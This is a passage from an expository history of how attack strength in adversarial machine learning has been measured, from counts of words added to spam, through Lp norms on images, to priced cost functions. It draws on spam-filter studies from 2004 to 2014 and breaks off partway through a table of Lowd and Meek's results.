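# How attack strength against machine learning has been measured, from words added to spam to Lp norms and token budgets

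## What an attack budget is and what it could measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of how to defend against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a junk email could get it past a filter. If the attacker may change anything, every filter fails, because the spammer can replace the advertisement with an ordinary meeting invitation. Researchers who test a system therefore limit what their simulated attacker may do, and this limit is called the attack budget. They have stated it in words added to an email, distances between images, units of text, dollars and hours. A claim that a system withstands attack holds only up to the budget used in the test, and its usefulness depends on what the budget's unit measures.

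### A spam filter and its attackers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Classifiers work on features, which are measured properties of the input, such as whether a given word occurs. The filter represents each email as a list of numbers, with 1 for each word present and 0 for each word absent, and the set of all such lists is the feature space. The simplest filters are linear. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and compares the total with a decision threshold. Training sets the weights using emails that people have already labelled.

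The threshold score above which a filter treats an email as spam often matters, because lowering it catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. In his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham combined the probabilities of individual words into one score and set the threshold at 0.9. He found that the exact value hardly mattered for his filter, since few emails scored in the middle of the range. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained filters with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features and set the thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of the legitimate mail.

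Suppose a spam filter scores each email by adding up the weights of five words, and sends it to the spam folder if the score is above 3.5. "Pills" weighs 3, "free" 2 and "click" 1, while "meeting" and "agenda" weigh −1.5 each. An email containing "free", "pills" and "click" scores 6 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", the score falls to 3 and the email reaches the inbox. Deleting "pills" also lowers the score to 3, with one change instead of two, but then the email no longer names what it is selling.

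Both tricks are evasion attacks: the attacker changes an input to the trained filter but not the filter itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to people whose filter retrains on incoming mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages with much the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", and the filter learns to treat those words as innocent. The American standards agency NIST (2025) places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment. Backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger in the training data and use it later, need access at both stages. A poisoner's budget is typically a number or share of training examples, whereas an evader's budget limits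 the change to a single input.

The budget is one part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A spammer might want any one advertisement to get through (the goal), know which words the filter uses but not their weights (the knowledge), and be able to change up to five words (the capability). The budget is then five words. An attacker may know every detail of the model, or may only be able to submit inputs and observe the answers, and each submission counts as one query. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one no experiment could contradict a claim of security.

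### The cheapest change, or the most damage

Researchers pose the evader's problem in two standard forms. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, and c(x, x′) for the cost function, the rule that assigns a price to the change. The first form looks for the cheapest change that works:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong.

Lowd and Meek used this form and named its answer the minimal adversarial cost. In the five-word example, with every word changed counting as 1, that cost is 1: delete "pills". The second form fixes a budget B and looks for the most harmful input within it:

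maximise the damage done by x′ over all x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ B.

With a budget of two words, and damage measured by how far the score falls, the best attack deletes "pills" and "free", leaving an email that contains only "click" and scores 1. When the size of the change is measured as a mathematical distance, attacks are usually called minimum-norm or fixed-budget attacks, as in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

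An answer to the first form also answers the second, provided that damage means simply a wrong classification. If the cheapest successful change to an email costs 3, the attacker succeeds at every budget of 3 or more and fails at every smaller one. So it is enough to find the minimum cost for each input and count:

robust accuracy at budget B = the share of inputs whose minimum cost is greater than B.

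An input that the classifier gets wrong before any attack needs an attack budget of 0, so it counts as a failure at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to images. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fraudulent websites, but counts only the sites that the detector caught before any attack.

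Suppose a filter catches ten spam emails, and the fewest changes needed to get each one past it are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9. At a budget of 2 changes the filter still catches five of the emails, and at a budget of 4 it catches two. For a second filter, six of the emails need 3 changes and four need 4. The average is 3.4 changes for both filters, but the second catches all ten emails at a budget of 2 and none at a budget of 4, so which filter is more robust depends on the budget. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) accordingly raises the maximum number of changes step by step, which gives a curve of results across budgets.

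One limit on the conversion is that attack algorithms seldom find the smallest change that works. The size of the change they do find is an upper bound on the minimum, so the resulting curve makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) explains that a guarantee needs a lower bound, which is harder to get. Allagan and colleagues could compute exact minima up to a fixed ceiling because their websites had only 30 features with three possible values each.

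Damage can also come in degrees. A spammer who has only estimated a filter's weights would want some margin, because an email estimated to score just under the threshold could still be caught. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attacks should change the input as little as possible. They consider minimal changes fine for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but think a security test should let the attacker use the whole budget to produce the most confident error possible.

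### Four ways to add up a change

For images the cost function is usually the size of the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original, and the usual measures of size are the Lp norms. Take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 features, each a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The four common norms are:

- L0, the number of pixels that change at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was.)
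- L1, the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is straight-line distance in the feature space.
- L-infinity, the largest change to any one pixel.

Compare an attack that changes three pixels by 0.5 each with one that changes every pixel by 0.03.

| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, 0.5 each | 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
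| All 784 pixels, 0.03 each | 784 | 23.5 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The two attacks are nearly equal under L2, because three squares of 0.25 add up to 0.75 and 784 squares of 0.0009 add up to about 0.71, but they are far apart under the other norms. Researchers write the largest permitted norm as epsilon. An L2 epsilon of 0.9 admits both attacks. An L-infinity epsilon of 0.1 admits the faint change to the whole image and rules out the three strong dots, while an L0 epsilon of 10 does the reverse. The 0.03 change is close to 8/255, a standard L-infinity limit for small photographs. The results also look different. Biggio and Roli compare the effect of small L2 and L-infinity changes to a slight blur, and that of L1 changes to salt-and-pepper noise.

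In the spam filter, each word feature can only be 0 or 1, so under the same formulas L0 and L1 both equal the number of words changed. L2 is the square root of that number, and L-infinity is 1 whether the spammer changes one word or a thousand. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for features of this kind. A limit on the number of words added to spam was therefore already a norm limit before anyone in the field used the term epsilon.

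### Work, lost value and visibility

The number in an attack budget might measure how much work the attacker does, how much value the attack loses by being altered, or how noticeable the change is.

The plainest reading of an attack budget is that it measures the attacker's work. Allagan and colleagues score a change to a phishing site by how long it takes to have an effect. A change the operator can make within a day counts as one unit, and one that needs weeks of outside accumulation, such as visitor traffic, counts as four. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) uses a cost that can be in dollars. Its example is a fraudster who must get past a detector that checks the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone certainly costs something, though it makes little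 sense to ask whether the switch is "imperceptible". The attacker's work also includes finding the change, which a measure of the finished input leaves out, so Lowd and Meek counted queries separately.

A budget could also measure how much value the message loses, which is different from the effort of changing it. Deleting "pills" from the five-word email takes no effort but ruins the advertisement. Lowd and Meek define cost relative to the email that makes the best sales pitch, and they expect removing the product's name to have a higher cost than removing most other words. Barreno and colleagues note that a disguised message may sell less, which limits how much disguise is practical. Graham, who hoped for such a loss, predicted in an interview with Haskins for the magazine *;login:* that filters would push spammers towards neutral text with a link. He said that spam would stop being profitable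 if the response rate to such mail fell low enough.

An attack budget can also measure how visible a change is, as it does in most work on images. Visibility matters when a person could notice the change and stop the attack, but often no one is in that position. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop or refilm the picture to get past a copyright detector. Viewers can see the alteration but don't mind it. The change is very large when measured by visibility, even though it takes the pirates little work and barely reduces the stream's value.

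Money can in principle combine all three in a single measure. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and their attacker proceeds only if the utility reaches a set minimum. The budget therefore depends on the gain. A fraudster who insists on $50 of profit can spend up to $150 to get a $200 transaction through and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 one. The risk of detection counts as an expected loss. The defender has to estimate these amounts from outside, which is difficult, although Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough.

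### When a budget tracks effort

A budget tracks effort if the attacks it ranks as stronger take real attackers more effort, and if it allows easy attacks and rules out impossible ones. The exact values it assigns matter less than their order, a point Allagan and colleagues make about their own units.

How well an L0 count, the number of pixels changed, reflects an attacker's work can depend on the setting. A program can change 784 pixels in an image file as easily as three, so the count doesn't measure work there, even though it makes one attack about 261 times the size of the other. Someone sticking patches on a road sign has to do more work to cover a larger area, so the count is a fair guide in that setting.

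Attack budgets often exclude attacks that are easy to carry out. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a popular scenario in the image literature, in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. They point out that the attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and falls outside any budget that allows only small perturbations. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is also easy, but for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. Budgets can also allow attacks that are impractical or impossible. Attackers have to produce real objects, such as emails, programs or transactions (the problem space), while many budgets limit changes to the features that represent those objects (the feature space). A small change in feature space may correspond to no program that still runs, or may require more time than the attacker has.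 Allagan and colleagues cite evidence that 95% of phishing campaigns end within 72 hours, and the stricter of their two price lists gives a fully established domain history an infinite price.

A budget may also serve to make defences comparable. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them because they are precise enough for researchers to build on each other's work. They add that a system which fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. That inference is sound where a real attacker can make those changes, as with an image file, but much weaker where the changes exist only in the feature space. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling case, and described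 most defence papers as studies of "toy games". Their complaint is with papers that claim a security motive, and they exempt earlier work on spam, where they think a limit on the number of changed features has a realistic justification.

For defences to be comparable, their ranking should not depend on an arbitrary choice of epsilon. Scionis and colleagues tested this on 20 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When they moved the L2 limit away from its usual value, 17 of the 20 shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against epsilon. This removes the need to choose an epsilon, but each norm still has its own ranking.

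## Counting the words added to spam, 2004 to 2005

In early 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming tried to beat POPFile, a spam filter he had written. He first added random words to a short spam message, with no way of learning which words helped. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

His second test gave the attacker feedback. He sent 10,000 spam messages to a single user, each containing random words and a web bug, a remote image that loads when someone opens the message and so shows that it arrived. He trained a second filter on the results and found a small set of words that could get a spam message past the first filter. Every copy had the same number of added words, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). The number of added words therefore can't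 be the reason some copies arrived and others didn't.

The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a mailing list for Python programmers, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words work against only one person's filter, so the spammer has to find them separately for each recipient, which Peters called expensive. At 10,000 test messages each, a million recipients would require 10 billion. Graham-Cumming (2004), replying in the same discussion, described an easier source of words, web pages that contain the recipient's address. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were purely legitimate. The method worked less well than web bugs, but he thought it practical.

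### What 100 words could buy

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, varied the number of words systematically later in 2004. They started from one very short spam for a spyware remover, consisting of a sender, a subject line, one sentence and a link. To this they added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 variants at each of seven counts. They did this once with words from a dictionary and once with a list of common English words, from which they had removed the spammy ones. Two filters then judged the variants. One of them, SpamBayes, has three verdicts: spam, legitimate and unsure. Its results, out of 1,000 variants at each count, include these:

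| Words added | Dictionary words: legitimate | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: legitimate | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 228 |
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

The other filter, CRM114, caught all the spam at every word count with either list, and it scored most of the common-word variants as more spam-like than before the words were added. Adding 100 words therefore produced 943 deliveries with one list against the first filter, but none with the other list or against CRM114.

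Even for SpamBayes, the number of words needed depends on what counts as success. Graham-Cumming later summarised the experiment as showing that 50 common words got a spam past the filter. But with 50 words added, SpamBayes classified none of the variants as legitimate and 984 as "unsure", so his figure holds only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

People who worked on SpamBayes doubted the test. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the message had almost no headers, the technical lines recording where an email came from, and that the spam and legitimate mail used for training came from different collections. According to an attendee's conference notes on an Apache Software Foundation wiki (2004), one of the experimenters said the two had left the headers out because, with mail from two sources, they would have given the filter obvious clues. Pitt (2004),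 in the same thread as Meyer, suspected that public collections of legitimate mail contain more common words than one person's inbox does. He also expected such words to become neutral or even spammy once enough spammers used them.

Meyer then reran the experiment. When SpamBayes was trained on public mail, it passed 781 of 1,000 variants with 100 common words added. When it was trained by the same method on Meyer's own mail, it passed none with either 100 or 400 words. Under a different training rule, adding more words to the message made SpamBayes, trained on his own mail, catch more of the variants. It classed 706 as spam at 50 words and 954 at 400. The unaltered message had a lower spam score in the public test than in the private one (0.93 against 0.998), so the added words didn't have to lower the score as much there. But both tests used the same program, message and word list, and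 differed only in the training mail.

### Good words and their weights

A count of added words is easier to interpret when the effect of each word on the filter is known. Lowd and Meek worked out this effect for two filters in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. In a good word attack, the spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail without changing the rest of the message.

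Both filters were linear, but they arrived at their word weights differently. The naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, from how often the word occurs in each kind of mail. The weight is essentially

log (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing it).

A word found in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail gets a weight equal to the logarithm of one quarter, about −1.4, so it counts as good. The maximum entropy filter, or logistic regression, sets all its weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. It let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms.

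Raw weights from two filters aren't comparable, so Lowd and Meek rescaled them. For each filter, they found the blocked spam message with the median score and set its distance above the threshold to 1. A word weighing −0.01 then covers 1% of that distance, and any set of words whose weights add up to −1 gets the median message, and about half of all the blocked spam, past the filter. The strongest good feature in the naive Bayes filter weighed −0.133, so an attacker needed at least eight features to get the median message through. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, but its strongest good feature weighed −0.635, nearly two thirds of the distance, so it was more exposed to an attacker who could find its best words.

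Attackers without access to the filter have to guess. Random dictionary words pushed messages the wrong way, towards spam, which Lowd and Meek put down to the random words that spammers were already using. The most frequent words in ordinary English did help, but the spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam did much better. Lowd and Meek drew these from four collections of text and estimated how many words from each would get the median spam through:

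| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussion groups | 257 | 149 |

The best source of words against one filter was the worst against the other. Lowd and Meek say that fewer than 150 words are enough "with the right corpus", but a spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which corpus is right. A spammer who didn't know which of the two filters was in use would do best with spoken English, and would have to plan on adding 256 words.

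### Words against queries

A spammer who can send test messages to the filter and see the verdicts can find better words. Lowd and Meek's procedure first finds a message that the filter only just classes as spam. It then adds dictionary words one at a time, and any word that gets the message through the filter counts as good. The simpler version stops when it has found enough good words. A longer version also ranks the words by checking which of them can outweigh a given spammy word, and keeps the strongest. Each check takes one query. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries used to find them in brackets.

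| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, best source of words | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

All three attacks in a column achieve the same result, so the table shows how many more queries it takes to find a shorter list. Against naive Bayes, the first 3,083 queries shorten the list by 53 words, to 59, or about 58 queries per word removed. Shortening it from 59 words to 29 takes another 58,899 queries, or nearly 2,000 per word. For the maximum entropy filter, the number of queries per word removed rises from about 33 to almost 5,900.

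Whether the shorter list is worth having depends on how many emails will use it. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries a reasonable cost for getting 10 million emails past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Their contrast can be turned into a rough break-even point. Suppose a query costs the spammer as much as sending one ordinary email, and each added word raises the cost of an email by a fraction k. The 29-word list saves 30 words in every email, so it beats the 59-word list when

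number of emails × 30 × k > 58,899.

With 10 million emails, the better list is worth the extra queries if each added word raises the cost of an email by more than about one five-thousandth. With 1,000 emails, each added word would have to cost almost as much as sending two more emails. No spammer faces a cost that high, so the extra queries are wasted for the small filter.

The value of k is probably tiny in most cases. A program can add 59 words as easily as 29, and the spammer can hide them from the reader. The effort lies in finding the words, so a count of added words can rank the harder attack as the easier one. By that count, the 29-word attack against naive Bayes takes about a quarter of the effort of the 112-word one, but it requires 61,982 test messages and an account behind the filter, while the longer list requires some public text and a word counter. Lowd and Meek reported both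 added words and test messages, which makes their table a better account of effort than either count alone.

The gap between word count and effort was even wider in an attack on training data that Graham-Cumming tried in 2006. He sent spam messages to a filter, each containing one made-up word, so the budget was one added word per message. The filter retrained itself on everything it received, and the many new spam words lowered the spam probability of all the old ones. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered, or about 3,400 for each delivery.

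The count is more useful for comparing two versions of the same filter. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that kept its weights closer to zero, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. The attacks also needed more queries, but never more than three times as many. The retrained filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

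### Retraining and the life of a word list

A list of good words works only until the filter learns to associate them with spam. Lowd and Meek tested this with lists of 1,000 good words. They added words from a list to each spam message, one at a time, until it got through the filter. If it was still blocked after 100 words, they restored the original message. Before retraining, the lists of best words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy. The simpler lists reduced it by 63% and 99.8%, respectively.

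They then retrained each filter on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam carried words from the same lists, and gave those messages extra weight. When tested on fresh spam that still had 100 words added from the same list, both filters blocked about as much as they had before any attack. The largest remaining loss was 0.15%.

If retraining makes a word list stop working, the spammer benefits from its 61,982 queries only until the next update, and then has to query the filter again to build another list. Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary, and it covered only one round. They assumed, and said they hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Retraining was the only defence they had found effective. They doubted a proposal by Dalvi and colleagues (2004) to adjust the filter in advance, partly because it assumed an attacker with complete knowledge.

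Other researchers measured added text as a proportion of the message. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a 2005 study in which Webb and colleagues mixed spam with portions of legitimate messages, sometimes using twice as much legitimate text as spam and sometimes half as much. The accuracy of four filters, which had reached 98% on normal mail, fell to between 50% and 75%, then improved after training on mixed messages. Unlike a word count, a proportion accounts for the length of the original spam. The defence proposed by Jorgensen and colleagues splits each email into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam. Good words in one part then no longer cancel bad words in another, so a budget that assumes one total score for the whole email no longer describes the attack.

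### What spammers did instead

In January 2004, Delio (2004), in *Random Acts of Spamness*, reported that experts saw random gibberish becoming common in spam. Few of those experts were impressed. Graham-Cumming told ClickZ's *Better Blocks, Better Spam* (2004) that the trick didn't work well unless the innocent words outnumbered the spammy ones, and Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, thought the random words made spam easier for modern filters to identify. These spammers were using the blind version of the attack, which took little effort and did worst in Lowd and Meek's tests. Wittel and Wu had expected spammers to adopt a stronger method only if they thought the gain exceeded the effort.

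Spammers put most of their ingenuity into tricks other than adding words. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004, and found some form of trickery in 80% of them. Some spammers broke up "Viagra" with comments in the page code that the reader never sees. Others cut the text into vertical strips and used a table to reassemble it on the screen. About 10% of the messages disguised the web address they were advertising. None of these tricks adds a good word, so their strength would be zero if measured by counting added words.

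In a favourite trick known as invisible ink, spammers added good words in white text on a white background. Counting the words measures the size of the addition but not its appeal to spammers, which is that the reader sees only the advertisement. Other methods can put off potential buyers. Peters had seen a few spammers send their advertisement as a reply to something the recipient had posted on a public mailing list, with the whole original message included. The recipient's own words would get it through the filter, but he expected people who opened it to be angry rather than ready to buy.

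Figures from Hotmail's volunteers, who were also the source of Lowd and Meek's training data, support this. According to the Apache conference notes, Geoff Hulten of Microsoft reported that the average number of tricks per spam rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004. By then, 20% of spam contained obscured words, and another 10% contained links to respectable websites, a trick that was absent the year before. Hulten's tally includes kinds of effort that a word count misses, though it doesn't measure how hard each trick was.

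Filters also looked at more than words. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues took 100 spam messages from May 2007, replaced suspicious words with synonyms, and disguised some of the rest by swapping letters. The number that got past DSPAM, which relies mainly on word statistics, rose from 25 to 56. The number that got past SpamAssassin rose only from 25 to 32, because that filter also checks links against a list of known spam sites. A single listed link could add more than 10 points to a message's score, and 5 points were enough to block it. To get past SpamAssassin, the spammer also had to keep moving the website, and a count of edited words leaves out that work.

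By 2006 many spammers had stopped giving filters text to read, so they had no need to add good words. Graham-Cumming's 2003 catalogue of spammers' tricks already included a message with no words, only a picture. Samosseiko and Thomas (2006) said that the best way to defeat text filtering was to avoid text, and the security company Kaspersky named graphics as a distinguishing feature of that year's spam. In Microsoft's *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012), a spam analyst described the 2006 wave of image spam as the first major campaign the analyst had seen that was good at evading filters.

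## Putting a price on each change, 2004 to 2014

A count of added words weights every word equally and leaves out every other kind of change. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) proposed a more general cost function. It assigns a separate value to each possible change to each feature, then adds up the values of the changes made in a disguise.

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, who receives a fixed gain for every spam that gets through. If the filter would pass an email, the spammer leaves it alone. If the filter would block it, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. Otherwise the spammer sends the email unaltered and the filter catches it. The attack budget therefore equals the gain. They point out that a spammer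 won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product, so the cost of a change can include lost sales as well as work.

### The cheapest disguise as a knapsack problem

The filter in this game is naive Bayes. Call the amount by which a blocked email's score exceeds the filter's threshold its gap. Each change lowers the score by some amount, at some price, and the spammer's problem is to

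minimise the total price of the changes, provided that together they lower the score by at least the gap.

This is a version of the knapsack problem. In the usual version, a hiker wants to pack the most valuable contents into a bag that can hold only so much weight. The spammer instead needs changes that reach a certain total value at the lowest total price. In both versions, each item is either included or left out, and the best single item may not belong to the best combination.

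The best attack can depend on how changes are priced. Dalvi and colleagues ran some of their tests on Ling-Spam, a collection of mail from a linguistics mailing list, where technical terms would make good words. Suppose a spam's score must fall by 6 to pass the filter. Adding "grammaticality" would lower it by 6, and adding "verb" or "noun" would lower it by 3. If every word costs one unit, the spammer adds "grammaticality" for 1 unit rather than the two short words for 2. If every letter costs 0.1 units, the 14 letters of "grammaticality" cost 1.4 and the 8 letters of "verb" and "noun" cost 0.8, so the spammer adds the two short words.

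Per-word prices also make the best attack easy to find. The spammer adds the most innocent words first and stops when the email gets through. No such shortcut works for per-letter prices. Suppose the spammer could also add "clause", which costs 0.6 and lowers the score by 5. A spammer who always picks the word with the largest fall per letter starts with "clause", then adds "verb" to close the remaining gap of 1, for a total cost of 1.0, even though "verb" and "noun" together would have been enough and cost only 0.8.

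Dalvi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. They got around this by rounding the scores to whole numbers and building a table of the cheapest way to close a gap of 1, 2, 3 and so on. They could also skip emails that were not worth disguising. If the gap is 50 and no change lowers the score by more than 2 per unit of price, a disguise must cost at least 25, so a spammer who gains 20 won't bother. Finding the best attack took less than 5 milliseconds per email with per-word prices and about 500 milliseconds with per-character prices. Both are practical, so computing time did not make per-word prices necessary.

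### Three price lists and a gain of 20

The experiments used three price lists:

- **One unit per added word.** The spammer won't touch the sales text and can only add words that the email doesn't already contain.
- **0.1 units per added character.** Dalvi and colleagues had in mind a hypothetical spammer who pays for each bit of mail sent.
- **One unit per synonym.** The spammer adds nothing, but can replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database.

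They set the gain at 20 in every case, which limits the attack to 20 added words, 200 added characters or 20 synonyms. (Strictly, the twentieth word would use up the whole gain.) They offer no data on spammers' earnings to support the figure, but only its ratio to the prices matters. A gain of 40 with words at 2 units each would produce the same limit. Although the game is framed in economic terms, the per-word experiment amounts to a fixed limit of 20 words. The word and character limits also allow different amounts of text, since 200 characters is enough for fifty 4-letter words but only fourteen 14-letter ones.

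Ling-Spam contains 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The table shows how many of the 481 each filter missed when blocking a legitimate email counted as ten times worse than missing a spam.

| Attack | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words, 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, 0.1 per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms, 1 per word replaced | 408 | 164 |

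With 20 added words, every spam got past the ordinary filter, so the test can't show whether 5 or 10 words would have been enough. A series of tests with smaller gains would have shown this. The synonym attack was the weakest against the ordinary filter, which still caught 73 messages. Most words have few synonyms, so the spammer had fewer changes to choose from.

### A filter that knows the prices

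Given an email, the adversary-aware filter looks for spam messages whose lowest-cost disguise within the spammer's budget would be exactly that email, and adds up their probabilities. An email that contains "grammaticality" and scores just under the threshold becomes suspicious if removing the word leaves a message that the ordinary filter would have blocked. An email far below the threshold is less suspicious, because a spammer minimising cost would have stopped adding words sooner.

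The filter needs the spammer's prices and gain for this calculation, so Dalvi and colleagues gave it the same figures they gave the attacker. They thought each side could roughly guess the other's figures in practice, and left the effect of wrong guesses to later work.

A wrong guess about the spammer's behavior could let through spam that an ordinary filter would catch. The adversary-aware filter assumes that spammers always disguise a message when their budget allows it, so its formula gives a probability of zero to any spam that they could have disguised within that budget but didn't. In the per-word test, the budget was large enough to disguise all 387 messages that the ordinary filter had caught, so the formula implies that the adversary-aware filter would have passed all 387 if the spammer had sent them unaltered. The same assumption reduced the number of legitimate emails blocked from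 two to zero in the two tests with added words, because the filter no longer counted an email that looked like undisguised spam as spam.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the per-word game for many rounds, with both sides adapting after each one. Once the spammer had used a set of good words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer switched to others. The old words then disappeared from spam, and a round later the filter no longer associated them with it. The filter's results kept alternating between two levels. Each added word counted as one unit, whether the spammer reused an old list or had to find new words.

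### Linear prices and the single changed feature

The attacker in this game knows every weight in the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek instead gave the attacker one spam, one legitimate email and the ability to send queries. They also dropped the gain, so their attacker never gives up, however high the cost of a disguise. The cost of sending a message x instead of the ideal spam, y, is a(x). The attacker aims for the minimal adversarial cost, which is the lowest a(x) among messages that get past the filter. Lowd and Meek wanted to know how close to this minimum an attacker could get without the number of queries growing too quickly as features were added.

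The answer depends on the cost function as well as the filter. At one extreme, suppose that every email is equally useful to the spammer. Then the attacker needs no queries at all, since the legitimate email already in hand is as good as any other. Lowd and Meek chose to study linear cost functions:

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − yₙ|.

Each a is a weight that sets how much a one-unit change in one feature counts. The formula is therefore a weighted L1 norm, and it becomes the ordinary L1 norm if every weight is 1. They chose this class of functions because it is "easy to analyze but still captures interesting adversarial problems".

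The analysis is easiest when features are continuous, meaning they can take any value. The lowest-cost way to evade a linear filter is then to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost per unit. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. One unit of change in feature A lowers it by 2 and costs 1, while one unit in feature B lowers it by 3 and costs 2. Using A alone takes three units and costs 3, using B alone takes two units and costs 4, and any mixture costs something in between. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can estimate them by changing one feature at a time until the filter's classification changes.

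This result depends a good deal on the cost function. The hundredth unit of change adds as much to the total as the first, and the attacker can push one feature to an extreme that no real email could have. In a word-based spam filter, a word such as "meeting" is either absent or present, so the spammer needs a combination of words, and choosing them is again a knapsack problem. Theeventual choice is harder still if the spammer must first discover the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-hard even to determine whether a given yes-or-no feature can ever affect the verdict.

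They avoided this problem by weighting every change equally, which they called a uniform linear cost function. Their algorithm starts from the legitimate email and lists its differences from the ideal spam. It undoes any difference the email doesn't need to pass the filter, then tries to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one. When neither step works any longer, the email has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass.

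For the proof, suppose another disguise needed fewer than half as many changes as the one the algorithm found. Its most helpful change would then have to help more than the two least helpful changes in the algorithm's disguise combined, so the algorithm could still have replaced those two with that one and would not have stopped. This argument requires every change to have the same cost, because otherwise the new change could cost more than the two it replaced. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that uniform costs are less expressive than linear ones in general, but said that they make some problems tractable.

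In tests on the Hotmail filters, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. More than half of its disguises had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which the algorithm never found a starting point, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against the maximum entropy filter. The table shows the median number of changes and queries for two lists of words the attacker could use.

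| Words available to the attacker | Naive Bayes: changes | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: changes | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
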